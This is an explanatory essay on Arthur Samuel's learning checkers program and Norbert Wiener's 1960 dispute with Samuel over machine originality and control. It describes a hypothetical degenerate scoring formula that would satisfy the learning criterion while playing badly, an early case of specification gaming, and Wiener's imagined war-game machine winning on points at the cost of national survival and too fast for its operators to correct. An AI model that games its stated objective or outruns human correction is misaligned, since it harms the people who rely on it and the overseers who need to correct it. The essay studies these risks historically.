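# Can learning machines exceed their programmers' intentions? Originality and control in game-playing programs

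## The question and how a game program learns

A game-playing program chooses moves in a game such as checkers, chess or Go. Since the 1950s, some of these programs have also learned by adjusting how they judge positions based on the games they play, so a trained program plays differently from the one its author wrote. Games suit this research because the rules are definite, the result is clear, and many people can tell good play from bad. They also offer a manageable setting for the older question of whether a machine can do anything that its makers did not, in some sense, put into it.

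The classic case is a checkers program that Arthur Samuel wrote for an IBM computer. In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959), Samuel reported that a computer could learn, in eight or ten hours of machine time, to play better checkers than the person who programmed it. Burck (1964), in the *Fortune* article *Will the computer outwit man?*, wrote that the program consistently beat Samuel. Suppose that in one of those games the program passes up a safe capture and makes an even trade instead. Samuel takes the trade for a mistake, but twenty moves later he loses because of it. He wrote the program, but he did not think of the move and would have advised against it, so it is unclear whether the move is his or the program's.

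The mathematician Norbert Wiener's *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) argued that learning checkers programs show originality and that their makers do not have fully effective control over them. Arthur Samuel replied in *Science* that September that, malfunctions aside, nothing comes out of a machine except what people have put in (Today in Science History, *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*).

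### Lovelace's remark and Turing's reply

The disagreement is older than the electronic computer. In 1843 Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical general-purpose computer that Charles Babbage designed but never completed. She wrote that the engine "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". She wanted to prevent exaggerated hopes, but she also warned in the same passage against undervaluing the machine once those hopes had faded. She noted that the engine could solve a formula nobody had worked out before, provided somebody knew the series of operations to go through. Her remark therefore allows the engine to produce results its operator didn't know, but not to originate its own procedure.

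In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, considered a version of her remark, that a machine can never take us by surprise. He answered that machines surprised him often, mostly because he had worked out what to expect hurriedly and carelessly. He expected the reply that such surprises come from a creative act by the observer and reflect no credit on the machine. Finding something surprising takes just as much of a creative act, he said, when the source is a person or a book. He thought the objection rested on a false assumption, to which philosophers and mathematicians are especially prone, that a mind that has a fact immediately has all its consequences too. The rules of checkers fit on a page, but nobody becomes a master just by reading them. Working out their consequences takes effort, so there may be some merit in doing it.

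In a 1951 BBC talk, *Can Digital Computers Think?*, Turing went further. He agreed that a machine does only what people order it to do, but said that people can give orders without knowing what will result, much as they can plant a seed without understanding germination. If a program did something interesting that its author had not anticipated, he was inclined to say that the machine "had originated something".

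Surprise alone proves less than this suggests, as an example in Turing's 1950 paper shows. He wrote a small program for the Manchester computer that answered any sixteen-figure number with another number, and he defied anyone to learn enough from its replies to predict new ones. Few programs could be harder to predict, yet it would be odd to call its output original. Unforeseen behaviour, meaning behaviour the designers did not predict, whether good or bad, is easy to produce. The argument in the 1951 talk therefore depends heavily on the word "interesting". To tell whether the checkers trade is more like the Manchester program's replies or a student's new idea, one has to look at how the program arrived at it.

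### How the program picks a move

No checkers program of Samuel's day could follow every line of play to the end. Samuel estimated that a complete exploration would involve about 10⁴⁰ choices, which would take some 10²¹ centuries at three billion choices a second. His program instead looked a few moves ahead and scored the positions it reached. Claude Shannon had proposed this approach for chess in a 1950 paper. A Stanford University history of computer chess credits that paper with first setting out both the scoring and the backward reasoning described below.

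The rule that does the scoring is an evaluation function: it gives a position a number for how good it is for the player. Samuel's was mainly a weighted sum. Each term measures one feature of the board as a difference between the two sides, and each term has a weight, a number that says how much the feature counts. Two terms will do for a toy version. Let P be the program's pieces minus the opponent's, and let M be the program's available moves minus the opponent's, a feature that players call mobility. With a weight of 4 on pieces and 1 on mobility,

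score = 4P + 1M

If the program is one piece ahead but has two fewer moves than its opponent, the position scores 4 × 1 + 1 × (−2) = 2.

In the position Samuel faced across the board, the sides have equal numbers of pieces, it is the program's turn, and it can make either of two captures. (In checkers, a player who can capture must do so, but may choose which capture to make.) The safe capture wins a piece without losing one, but leaves the program's other pieces cramped. The trade lets the opponent take a piece back at once, but leaves the program more room. The opponent has two replies to each capture, so look-ahead search, which tries out possible moves and replies before choosing, reaches four positions.

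| Program's move | Opponent's reply | P | M | Score with mobility weight 1 | Score with mobility weight 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe capture | A | +1 | −2 | 2 | 0 |
| Safe capture | B | +1 | −1 | 3 | 2 |
| Trade | C | 0 | +1 | 1 | 2 |
| Trade | D | 0 | +5 | 5 | 10 |

With the mobility weight at 1, the best of the four positions scores 5 and comes after the trade. The program should not just aim for that position, because, as Samuel pointed out, reaching the highest score would require the opponent's cooperation. The standard remedy, minimax, works backwards from the scored positions and assumes that the opponent will choose the reply that is worst for the program. This makes the safe capture worth 2 and the trade worth 1, so the program makes the safe capture.

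If the mobility weight rises from 1 to 2 and nothing else changes, the safe capture is worth 0 and the trade 2, so the program trades. For any positive mobility weight w, the safe capture is worth 4 − 2w and the trade is worth w. The two are equal at w = 4/3, and above that the program gives up the extra piece for mobility. A player who weighs mobility at 1 will see the trade as a blunder, but whether it is one depends on what happens after the point where the search stopped.

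A person can check this example by hand, but the version of Samuel's program that learned its weights used sixteen terms at a time in addition to the piece count, and it could follow some lines of play twenty moves ahead.

### Where the weights come from

A programmer can type in the weights, but a learning program sets at least some of them from experience. Roughly, Samuel's program compared its score for a position with the score that look-ahead produced a little later in the game. If the first score was 1 and the later one was 4, the first was probably too low, so the program gave more weight to the features that had counted in its favour and less to those that had counted against it. After enough such corrections, the mobility weight could move from 1 to 2 without anyone having decided that it should.

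The program needs games from which to make its corrections. In self-play it trains against copies of itself, so it needs no human opponent. Samuel found self-play especially good in the early stages of learning.

Many later programs learn from a reward, a number they are trained to maximize. Turing described the principle in 1950. He proposed building a machine so that a reward makes the events just before it more likely to recur, and a punishment makes them less likely to. He noted that a teacher who can communicate only through rewards and punishments can convey no more information than the total number of them. For chess, the online notes *3.2 Goals and Rewards* give the reward as +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. This single number covers a whole game and doesn't show which moves led to the result. By setting it, the designer specifies what counts as success but almost nothing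 about how to play.

### Specification and intention

Saying that Samuel "programmed" the trade confuses specification with intention. The specification is everything the designers fixed in advance: the rules, the goal or reward, the learning method and the training conditions. The intention is what they wanted the program to do, whether or not the specification captures it.

Samuel fixed the sign of the piece-advantage term himself and did not let the learning procedure change it. He wrote that with the sign reversed, the program would play "give-away" checkers, where the aim is to get rid of one's pieces. Learning could then only make it better at giving them away. The program would still work as written, so only someone who knew what Samuel wanted could tell that it had gone wrong.

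A goal that is nearly right can go unnoticed for much longer than a reversed sign, which would show up within a few moves. Piece advantage is itself a stand-in for winning, since a checkers player loses by having no move left, usually because they have run out of pieces. The chess notes warn against rewarding captures for a similar reason: the program may go after pieces and lose the game as a result. In most positions, taking a piece and trying to win lead to the same move, so a designer could watch many games before seeing a position where they differ.

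The trade fits neither pattern. Samuel wanted the program to win and specified that it should try to, and the trade helped it do so, but he had no intention about this particular move. A program can therefore go beyond what its author had in mind while doing exactly what its author wanted.

### Three readings of an unforeseen move

The trade was arguably original. Originality here means producing something new and valuable that nobody can credit simply to the designer, though philosophers dispute the exact test. Samuel had not thought of the trade, it won the game, and the program learned the weight behind it by playing. But checkers masters may already have known the move, and being new to one person is a weak test of novelty.

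Another is unexpected generalisation, where training on one range of positions changes how the program plays in others in a way nobody predicted. A mobility weight that grew in crowded middle games might lead the program to choose a trade in a quite different kind of position. The outcome can be good or bad. Samuel's weight-learning program soon played a good middle game, but after 28 games it had not learned to win a certain ending with two kings against one.

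Samuel favoured a third reading, that the move was a product of the specification. He told Burck that the program beat him through memory, accuracy and speed, without using any technique unknown to people. Mobility was on the list of features because Samuel had put it there. The program chose among terms that he supplied, and he had found no satisfactory way for it to generate its own.

Taken broadly, this last reading is true of everything a working program does. The give-away game follows from its specification, and so do the scrambled numbers. To explain the trade in particular, a defender has to make the stronger claim that the idea was already in what Samuel wrote and that a careful reader could have found it there. This claim is plainly right for two terms and four positions. It becomes harder to believe as the search deepens, as learning sets more of the weights, and as the designer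 supplies less beyond the rules of the game and a reward for winning.

The readings overlap, so evidence for one doesn't necessarily count against the others. The trade follows by arithmetic from the weights, but those weights may have come from quite different positions, and the trade may still be new to checkers and worth learning from.

### Four powers of control

Who deserves credit for a move is a separate question from who controls the program. Control consists of four powers: setting the goal, predicting the behaviour, explaining it afterwards, and stopping or correcting it in time. A designer can have some of these powers without the others.

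Samuel set the goal by fixing the sign of the piece term. He could not reliably predict the program's moves without running it or repeating its calculations. If he could have predicted them in his head, he would have been able to play as well as the program did. Explaining the moves was easier because the program frequently listed its leading terms and their standing. With the weights and scores, he could have traced the trade to mobility, as the table does. He could also manually return the learning to an earlier state when it went wrong.

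Turing wrote that the teacher of a learning machine would often be "very largely ignorant" of what was going on inside it, but might still be able to predict its behavior to some extent. Samuel was closer to the opposite position, because he could read his program's weights but its moves still surprised him.

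## Samuel's checkers program, 1955 to 1967

Samuel had a checkers program running on an IBM 701 in 1952. He finished the first version that learned in 1955 and showed it on television in February 1956. In his 1959 paper, he contrasted two ways of making a machine learn. One starts from a randomly connected network and shapes it through reward and punishment. He thought this might eventually lead to general-purpose learning machines, but practical devices looked a long way off. He chose the other, which starts from a highly organised program that can learn only certain specific things, so he had to decide a good deal in advance. But because he was studying learning, he resisted the temptation to give the program standard openings or other human knowledge of how to play.

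### Look-ahead and the scoring polynomial

The program usually took about 30 seconds to choose a move. Counting each side's moves separately, it looked at least three moves ahead in the opening. It stopped there and scored the position unless a capture had just happened, a capture was about to happen, or one side could offer an exchange. From the fifth move of the search on, it continued only along lines where another capture was waiting, and it always stopped at twenty moves, where it ran out of memory for the search. The program kept searching during exchanges because a piece count taken halfway through one is misleading. If it stopped after its own capture, just before the opponent took a piece back, it would score itself a piece ahead.

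Samuel called his evaluation function a scoring polynomial. The program tested separately for a lost game, in which one side cannot move. Piece advantage was next in importance, with kings and men valued at three to two. The program would therefore trade three men for two kings, or the reverse, if the exchange improved its position. Samuel also made the program favour trades when it was ahead and avoid them when behind, as good players usually do. The remaining terms represented intermediate goals that tend to lead to a gain in pieces later. He had tried more abstract schemes, such as describing a position by how the pieces were spread around the board's axes, but none worked without the usual checkers concepts.

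### Rote learning

In the simplest kind of learning, the program stored positions from its games with the scores that look-ahead had given them. Suppose it always searches three moves ahead. If a position at the end of the search is already stored, its score reflects three further moves, so the program in effect searches six moves ahead. It then stores this deeper score, which it can use in a later game to search nine moves ahead.

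The stored wins caused an unexpected problem when the program had two kings against one. Almost every such position is a win for the stronger side, so every line the program examined ended in a winning score, and the scores did not distinguish the moves that made progress. Samuel fixed this by shrinking the score slightly with each move of look-ahead, so that the program took the quickest win when ahead and the slowest loss when behind. He called this a sense of direction, and several of his early attempts at learning had failed without it.

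For these experiments Samuel set the weights himself. He tried several sets on games from checkers books and kept one that agreed well with the masters' moves. The scoring formula had only four terms: piece advantage, denying squares to the opponent, mobility, and a mixture of centre control and advancement. The store grew to about 53,000 positions, and the program deleted those that had gone unused for too long. It learned to play very good openings and to recognise most won and lost endings many moves in advance. Its middle game improved little, and Samuel estimated that improving it would take at least twenty times as many positions. He rated the program a better-than-average novice. His later remark that the program won through memory, accuracy and speed fits this version well, since learning let it look further ahead without changing how it evaluated a position.

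### Learning by generalisation

Samuel's other method stored general lessons as weights instead of storing individual positions. The program now had 38 terms besides piece advantage and used 16 of them at a time. Most were simple features, such as mobility or the number of kings in the centre. The rest combined two features. For example, a term might be 1 when a side led in mobility but not in control of the centre, and 0 otherwise.

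Samuel's early attempts to have the program generalise while playing both sides of a game went badly, so he split it into two players, Alpha and Beta. Alpha adjusts its weights after each of its moves, while Beta keeps the same weights for a whole game. If Alpha wins, Beta receives a copy of Alpha's weights. If Beta wins, Alpha gets a black mark, and after three black marks the program sets Alpha's leading weight to zero. Samuel pictured learning as a search for the highest point in a landscape with many lesser peaks. Small corrections can leave the program stuck on a lesser peak, and setting the leading weight to zero was meant to move it off.

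Alpha bases its corrections on a number that Samuel called delta. At each turn, Alpha takes the score that look-ahead gives the current position and subtracts the score it gave the position at its previous turn. If the score rises from 1 to 4, as in the earlier example, delta is +3. Both scores come from the same imperfect weights, but Samuel argued that one could still correct the other because the quality of a program's scoring matters less the further ahead it searches. Researchers now use the term temporal-difference learning for learning from the difference between successive estimates.

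Delta does not change the weights directly. For each term, Alpha keeps a correlation, a number between −1 and +1 that records how far the sign of the term's contribution to the earlier score has tended to match the sign of delta. After a move, the correlation C changes as follows:

new C = old C + (s − old C)/N

Here s is +1 if the signs match and −1 if they don't. N starts at 16 and rises in steps to 256, so each move counts for less as the program gains experience. A correction counts double if the piece balance has changed, and four times if delta is large enough to indicate an almost certain win or loss. When a correlation falls below zero, the program reverses the term's sign, so it starts to penalise a feature it had rewarded.

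The program then uses the correlations to set the weights. The term with the largest correlation gets a preset maximum weight, and the others are scaled down from it by powers of 2. To find the ratio between two weights, the program divides the larger correlation by the smaller, drops any fraction, and raises 2 to the resulting whole number. If mobility has a correlation of 0.6 and centre control has 0.2, the result is 3, so mobility gets 2³, or 8, times the weight of centre control.

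Suppose that in the next correction the mobility term is zero, centre control favours Alpha, and delta is positive but not large. Mobility's correlation stays at 0.6. With N at 16, the correlation for centre control rises to 0.2 + 0.8/16 = 0.25. The ratio falls to 2.4 and the weights now stand at 4 to 1, so one move has halved mobility's relative weight.

The weights that Samuel printed after 42 games differ from one another far more than this rule implies. Correlations of 0.45 and 0.10 should give weights in a ratio of 16 to 1, but the printed weights are 2¹⁸ and 2⁴, a ratio of 16,384 to 1. Samuel does not explain the difference. With weights this unequal, the few terms with the largest weights decide most choices, and the others do little more than break ties.

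The program also replaced weak terms. After each move, it put a mark against the active term with the lowest correlation. When a term had eight marks, the program moved it to the bottom of the reserve list of 22 and replaced it with the term at the top. This happened every eight moves on average, so a discarded term got another chance after about 176 moves.

### Two series of games

Samuel began the first series of 28 games with an arbitrary set of 16 terms, all with equal weights. Alpha won 16 games and lost 12.

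| Games | Alpha's wins and losses | Changes of leading term | Quality of play |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 3–4 | at least 14 | extremely poor |
| 8–14 | 6–1 | at least 8 | improving, but still rather bad |
| 15–21 | 5–2 | at least 8 | "tricky but beatable" |
| 22–28 | 2–5 | at least 4 | "a better-than-average player" |

Alpha had its worst results when it was playing its best, because Beta had been copying Alpha's weights after Alpha's wins and was improving too. The score between them is therefore a poor measure of how strong either one was.

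At least 20 different terms led the list at some time. Two of them lost the lead and later regained it with their signs reversed, so a feature that had counted heavily in favour of a position came to count heavily against it. Samuel took these changes as a sign that the learning was not yet stable.

Samuel traced the trouble to faults in his own procedure. When Beta blundered, delta came out positive, and Alpha credited features that had not contributed to the result. Samuel therefore limited the corrections for positive values of delta. New terms had been entering too often and becoming dominant on little evidence, so he cut replacements to one every 32 moves. Alpha had also been crediting positions that allowed a spectacular move instead of the earlier ones that had prepared it. To reduce this error, he let Alpha compare scores over a longer stretch of play when delta was small. A chance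 win could also pass poor weights to Beta, so he required Alpha to win a majority of games before Beta copied its weights.

In the first 28 games of a new series, Alpha won 18, lost 4 and drew 6. Samuel warned against comparing these figures too closely with the earlier ones. Beta now copied Alpha less often, partly because of the new rule and partly because a programming error disabled copying for some of the tests. Alpha may have lost less often simply because Beta was not keeping up.

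The record of the weights, which began to settle after 31 or 32 games, is better evidence of learning. Around game 13 or 14, the program's adjustments showed that many of its terms had started with the wrong sign. Samuel had said in advance that he did not know the correct signs, so the program supplied information he lacked, at least by the measure of success he had given it.

The program's style owed little to human play. It never learned to open a game conventionally, and its openings tended to be weak, so although they were new, they fall short of originality as defined here. Its middle game was good, and once it was a piece ahead it usually won quickly. It failed to learn the ending in which two kings face a lone king in a double corner. Samuel thought generalisation worked best when the consequences of a move came soon. Rote learning helped more when the consequences were long delayed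 or when a position called for a specialised technique, as this ending does.

### What Samuel fixed

According to the paper's abstract, the program started with the rules, a sense of direction and a "redundant and incomplete" list of features. Samuel had fixed much more, including the relative value of kings, the depth of search, and the correction procedure with all its thresholds. The list of features by itself limited what the program could learn, because practice could not give weight to a feature that was not on it. Many of the features were loosely related to what experts look for. Samuel had found others more or less by accident, and some of the experts' concepts were missing because he had not managed to define them.

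The learning procedure could not change the piece-advantage term. If Samuel had reversed the term's sign, learning from delta would have made the program steadily better at give-away checkers. Losing a piece would raise the score, so delta would tend to be positive when Alpha was about to lose one. Other terms would then gain weight if they predicted losses. Samuel accordingly described the sign as one of the instructions that define the machine's task.

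The same term closed a loophole that Samuel discussed in a footnote. Learning aimed to make the score of the current position match the score that look-ahead gave further on. Samuel reasoned that if the match were perfect, scoring a position without searching would be as good as searching to the end of the game. The footnote points out a fallacy in this argument, which is that the program could achieve a perfect match by keeping only terms that never change and have nothing to do with good play, such as the number of squares on the board, which is always 64. The two scores would then always agree and delta would always be zero. By its own criterion the program would have nothing left to learn, yet it would rate every move equally.

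Samuel guarded against this by forcing the program to include piece advantage in its score. Captures change the piece count, so the score cannot stay constant, and the other terms receive weight only if they help predict gains and losses of pieces. He worked this problem out on paper and did not report the program ever behaving this way. His footnote is still an early description of what researchers now call specification gaming, where a system scores well on the stated goal in a way its designers did not want.

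Samuel also intervened by hand. Besides returning the learning to an earlier state, he could change the rules for search depth by altering single items of data. The program reported how much each discarded term had been used, so he could remove terms that persistently failed and write new ones. His largest interventions came between the two series, when he worked out why the learning was going wrong and rewrote the procedure. The later program got its weights from its games, but Samuel had made it stable, which allowed him and Wiener to interpret the case in opposite ways in 1960.

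### The game against Robert Nealey

The program owed much of its fame to one game in 1962. Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman, who were editing the anthology *Computers and Thought*, had asked Samuel for the program's best game. Samuel responded by challenging Robert Nealey, a blind checkers player from Stamford, Connecticut, and the program won. The IEEE Computer Society's *Arthur Lee Samuel*, a short biography, describes Nealey as the Connecticut state champion and the fourth-ranked player in the nation.

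The University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy* reprints a much less flattering account from Jonathan Schaeffer's book *One Jump Ahead* (1997). Nealey did not win the state title until 1966, four years after the game, and no recognised master had ever won that event. He had also not played in the leading national tournaments. Schaeffer analysed the game with Chinook, a far stronger checkers program of the 1990s. Chinook's analysis showed a draw until White's sixteenth move, when Nealey moved the last man guarding his back row and let the program get a king without giving anything up. Only one move would have kept the draw. Chinook could find the forced loss by searching 11 moves ahead, but a program called milhouse, discussed on the hobbyist blog brainwagon, chose the same move as Nealey after searching 18 moves ahead.

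Samuel's program then made a bad mistake of its own on its 25th move. Samuel's notes to the game marked the move as a masterstroke that made the win certain, but Chinook's analysis showed that it weakened the program's back row and would have let Nealey get a king and draw. Nealey missed the chance and conceded two moves later. He wrote afterwards that the machine had played "a perfect ending without one misstep". Both the programmer and the opponent had admired a blunder, so the admiration of the people present is weak evidence that a move was good, even in a game the program wins.

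In a rematch of six games by post, Nealey won one and drew five. He said that by sticking to its instructions, the program might find an extraordinary move that a gifted and imaginative person would never find. He considered its "complete lack of imagination" to be "its most formidable strength", and attributed its brilliant moves to the depth of its calculations.

### Signature tables and the losses to masters

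A weighted sum cannot easily represent interactions between features. Mobility adds the same amount to the score whether or not a player controls the centre, and the terms that paired two features covered only a few such interactions. *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II* (1967) describes a replacement that Samuel called signature tables, which grew out of a proposal by Arnold Griffith, an MIT graduate student.

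A signature table reduces each feature to a few possible values, such as +1 if the player is ahead on it, 0 if the sides are level and −1 if the player is behind. Five such features have 3⁵ = 243 possible combinations, and the table holds a separate learned value for each. Samuel stacked the tables in layers. In one version, 27 features fed nine tables, whose outputs fed three more, and a final table produced the score. He kept a separate set of tables for each of six phases of the game.

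Samuel also switched to training the program on positions from a collection of about 250,000, taken from masters' published games. The program adjusted its tables according to the moves the masters had played. This trained it to agree with human experts, whose advice Samuel had largely kept out of the 1959 experiments.

To compare the two methods, Samuel counted how many of the other available moves the program rated below the master's move (L) and how many it rated equal or higher (H). He then calculated (L − H)/(L + H). After more than 170,000 moves, the signature tables reached 0.48 and the weighted sum 0.26, which means the tables rated about 74% of the alternatives below the master's move, compared with 63% for the weighted sum. These figures measure how well the program agreed with masters when it used almost no look-ahead, so they don't directly show how much better it would play in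 a full game.

The masters' games also reveal a weakness in the 1959 procedure. One of Samuel's original terms, GUARD, measured control of the back row, which Nealey had disastrously given up. During the second series the program discarded this term without ever having adjusted it. When Samuel later fitted a weighted sum to about 150,000 moves from master play, GUARD was among the four heaviest terms in five of the six phases of the game. The program had probably discarded it because it rarely came into play. Samuel observed in 1967 that most of his heavily weighted terms were zero for most moves but very useful when they were not. A term that is usually zero has little chance to build up a correlation, and the 1959 program discarded the term with the lowest correlation. Its neglect of the back row therefore probably came from a rule that Samuel had written, though he does not seem to have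 foreseen this effect.

The newer program also searched more efficiently. It used alpha-beta pruning to skip lines of play that could not affect its final choice, which could cut the work by a factor of a thousand or more. Samuel added riskier shortcuts that dropped moves if they looked unpromising after a brief search. These tended to eliminate pitches, the checkers term for giving up a piece to gain a positional advantage that only shows later. Samuel tried several remedies but found none satisfactory. Sacrifices are among the moves most likely to strike an opponent as inventive, and the program was liable to reject them before examining them properly.

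Checkers masters complained that the program followed no consistent plan, since it treated every position as a new problem. Samuel tried to make it stick to a strategy by giving extra weight to whichever groups of features stood out at the start of its search. The results disappointed him, and he dropped the idea for the time being.

Strong players continued to beat the program. In 1965, when it still used a weighted sum of 20 terms, it lost all four postal games to the world champion, Walter Hellman, but drew one hurried game with him across the board. K. D. Hanson, the Pacific Coast champion, beat more recent versions twice. According to the University of Alberta page, Hellman and his challenger, Derek Oldbury, each played it four times at the 1966 world championship match and won every game. Samuel noticed that the masters who beat the program had all asked searching questions about how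 it worked, whereas good players who failed to win usually seemed to be in awe of it and made little attempt to understand it.

The program outplayed Samuel, but this was a more modest achievement because he was, as he wrote in the 1967 paper, "not a very good checker player". He still listed the program's features himself, with help from experts who could seldom put their knowledge into words. He had hoped the program would generate its own features, but he wrote that this goal was as far off as it had seemed in 1959.

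## The 1960 dispute between Wiener and Samuel

Samuel's first paper on the program appeared in July 1959. On 27 December that year, Wiener, an MIT mathematician and a pioneer of cybernetics (the study of communication and control in machines and living things), lectured to the American Association for the Advancement of Science in Chicago. His main example was learning checkers programs, and *Science* printed a version of the lecture on 6 May 1960. Wiener wanted to refute the belief, which he attributed to the man in the street, that nothing can come out of a machine unless somebody has put it in. He objected in particular to the inference that a machine must stay subject to its makers, who can step in at any time and change what it is doing.

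Even if machines cannot originate anything, it does not follow that people can control them. A runaway train originates nothing, yet its driver may be unable to stop it. Wiener also denied that machines cannot originate anything, and Samuel replied mainly by defending that belief. Much of the dispute is therefore about originality, although Wiener's warning was about control.

### From checkers to purposes

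Wiener's argument can be set out in five steps:

1. A learning program revises the weights it uses to judge positions, so its strategy, and not only its individual moves, may be one that nobody foresaw.
2. After 10 to 20 hours of play, such a program can beat the person who wrote it at checkers.
3. The people who design and operate learning machines lose an effective understanding of many of the steps by which the machines reach their conclusions.
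4. They may work out those steps eventually, but perhaps not before the machine has acted, so their criticism may come too late.
5. Anyone who uses a machine that they cannot correct in time should therefore make sure beforehand that its purpose is the one they really want.

Wiener conceded that people may, in principle, eventually be able to understand the behaviour of any machine they can build. But understanding it might take them far longer than the machine needs to act, perhaps generations. He compared them to a driver who sees a wall too late to brake.

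Wiener also did not think an off switch would be enough to control a machine. Patients with locomotor ataxia may have good muscles, but they cannot stand up because they lack the nerve signals that convey their body's position. Similarly, an operator may have a working switch but not know enough about what the machine is doing to stop it in time.

The more of its policy a machine can revise, the more its makers lose track of what it is doing. Wiener described a series of levels. At the lowest, a program plays by fixed weights and seems rigid to its opponents. At the next, it searches a record of past games for the weights that best fit the wins. Above that, it judges how much of the past is still relevant, since chess players may have found the answer to a policy that used to win. He compared these levels with Bertrand Russell's logical types, a hierarchy of classes, classes of classes and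 so on, and thought it futile to look for a policy that was best at all of them. Engineers had already built very successful machines of the lowest type and were beginning on the next. He saw no definite limit to how far machines could go, though he expected the brain to remain better at some level for a long time.

Samuel's program fits this scheme well. It took over one level of policy by setting its own weights. Samuel worked at the level above, where he decided how much the program's past experience should count and rewrote the learning procedure when it proved unstable.

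Wiener's main example of a badly chosen purpose was a learning machine that decides when to launch nuclear weapons, a use he thought quite possible. Such a machine could not learn from real nuclear wars, because the number it needed would probably wipe out humanity. It would have to train on a war game, with rules for what counts as victory. If those rules differed from what the country really wanted, the machine might find a policy that won on points "at the cost of every interest we have at heart", including national survival.

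Wiener found the same danger in stories about magic. The sorcerer's apprentice makes a broom carry water and nearly drowns because he cannot stop it. In W. W. Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw", a man uses a talisman to wish for £200, then learns that factory machinery has killed his son and that his son's employer is sending £200 in consolation. Wiener also gave the commercial example of a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. Its owner may go bankrupt from a stock of unsaleable bottles before learning he should have stopped production six months earlier.

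None of these cases requires originality. The broom carries water, as the apprentice told it to. Wiener's warning applies even to machines that don't learn, though learning adds to the danger because a machine may find ways of reaching a badly stated goal that its makers never thought to rule out. He had reached this view years before Samuel's program learned anything. Pessimists Archive's *The Original AI Doomer* quotes his 1949 draft for *The New York Times*, in which he predicted that machines would do what people ask and "not what we ought to ask them to do". *The Virtuous Machine* (2018) treats the *Science* article as an early description of what AI ethicists call the value alignment problem, the problem of matching a machine's goals to human values that people can hardly spell out.

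Some of Wiener's other comparisons fit his argument about badly stated purposes less well. He cited the genie in the *Arabian Nights* who has vowed to kill whoever frees him from his jar. That genie is dangerous because of what he wants, not because he takes requests literally. Wiener also likened intelligent machines to a clever Greek slave who comes to dominate his Roman master, and he wrote that the novelist Samuel Butler's prophecy of machines ruling people was coming "nearer and nearer". These examples suggest a machine with a will of its own, an idea that Wiener's argument does not need and that was easier for Samuel to attack.

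### Samuel's reply

Samuel answered Wiener in *Science* on 16 September 1960. Today in Science History reprints extracts in which he wrote that a machine is not a genie, does not work by magic and has no will. Pessimists Archive quotes the central sentence: "Wiener to the contrary, nothing comes out which has not been put in".

Samuel recognised that a machine can seem to have intentions. He wrote that these are either the programmer's own, specified in advance, or "subsidiary intentions" derived from them by rules the programmer also specified. He argued that the machine cannot do any of this until somebody has instructed it how to proceed. He concluded that anyone who thinks otherwise must either believe in magic or believe that human will is an illusion and that people's actions are as mechanical as a machine's.

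In the checkers program, the specified intention would be to win. If the program came to value mobility highly, that preference would be a subsidiary intention, because nobody typed it in but it was derived from Samuel's goal through his correction rule. This is a better position than the slogan about putting in and getting out. On this view, the program can surprise the programmer, but the surprising behavior still serves his chosen purpose and results from his chosen method.

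But Samuel probably did not intend a weight he did not know. Suppose a traveller asks an agent for the cheapest flight to Rome, and it leaves at four in the morning. The traveller intended to take the cheapest flight, whichever it was, but it would be odd to say that they had intended all along to leave at four. Similarly, Samuel wanted each term to have whatever sign and weight would help the program win, without knowing which those were. When the program reversed many of the signs, it carried out this general intention. But the opposite signs would have fit that intention equally well, so the explanation for the signs the program arrived at lies in the games rather than in what Samuel intended.

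The back-row term is a harder case for Samuel. The program had discarded this valuable term, probably because of his own rule for replacing weak ones. Its neglect of the back row came from applying his rules to his goal, so it ought to count as a subsidiary intention, yet it worked against that goal. If it does count, a machine's subsidiary intentions can conflict with the intention they came from, which is very close to what Wiener feared. If it doesn't, an intention derived by the programmer's rules is not necessarily the programmer's, and Samuel's reply needs some other test. He could not easily blame a malfunction, the one exception he allowed, because the program was doing what he had written.

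### What "put in" means

Anyone who ran the same program through the same games would get the same weights. In this sense, Samuel put in everything that determined the result. But a theorem is likewise determined by its axioms, and people still have to discover it, as Turing's answer to Lovelace implied. The claim that Samuel put everything in is false if it means that he had the finished weights in some form before the program ran.

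Wiener drew much the same distinction in *God and Golem, Inc*, a book whose preface he dated August 1963. He agreed that the designer builds in all the machine's unexpected intelligence "in one sense", but denied that the designer must have foreseen all its new habits. If Samuel had foreseen them, Wiener argued, he should have had no difficulty beating the program.

This last argument is weaker than it looks, because an engineer can understand everything a calculator does and still lose to it at long division. Samuel explained his own defeats similarly. The reversed signs are better evidence for Wiener, because in that case the program did more than use Samuel's own knowledge faster than he could.

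Samuel's appeal to human will does little to support his argument. He treated the idea that people's actions are mechanical as too absurd to accept, so a reader who doesn't find it absurd has no reason to agree with him. Wiener had come some way towards accepting that idea. In the book he wrote that the program's method of learning checkers was "no different in principle" from a person's. The program could choose among fewer policies than a person could, but he thought that a player's intelligence and imagination limited their choices in essentially the same way.

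We can judge Wiener's warning without settling the question of free will. Even a machine with no will to rebel can do harm, because it cannot object to a foolish order. In "The Sorcerer's Apprentice," the broom has no will, but it nearly drowns the apprentice by fetching water as he ordered.

The point about will is more useful for assigning responsibility. If the intentions are the programmer's, nobody can excuse a disaster by blaming the machine. Wiener held the same view and argued it more forcefully. He attacked the "gadget worshiper", who hands a dangerous decision to a machine partly to avoid answering for it, and compared this to shipwrecked sailors drawing lots to decide whom to eat first.

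Both men also accepted that a person has to set the goal. Samuel did so in his program when he fixed the sign of the piece-advantage term. His 1959 paper has better examples of the danger Wiener described than Wiener's own article, in the give-away player and the scoring formula that only counts the squares on the board. Samuel concluded from the programmer's role that the machine remains an instrument of human purposes, while Wiener concluded that people should state those purposes correctly, especially if they will not be able to correct them later.

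### Wiener's facts

The figure of 10 to 20 hours is, if anything, cautious, since Samuel had reported eight or ten. The program's victories over him may not have lasted. In the book, Wiener wrote that the program beat Samuel rather consistently for a considerable period, but that Samuel could win again after a little more instruction and practice. He repeated this in *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, a February 1964 interview in U.S. News & World Report. In October 1964, Burck still described the program as beating Samuel consistently. Wiener's argument holds even if the program outplayed its author for only a few months.

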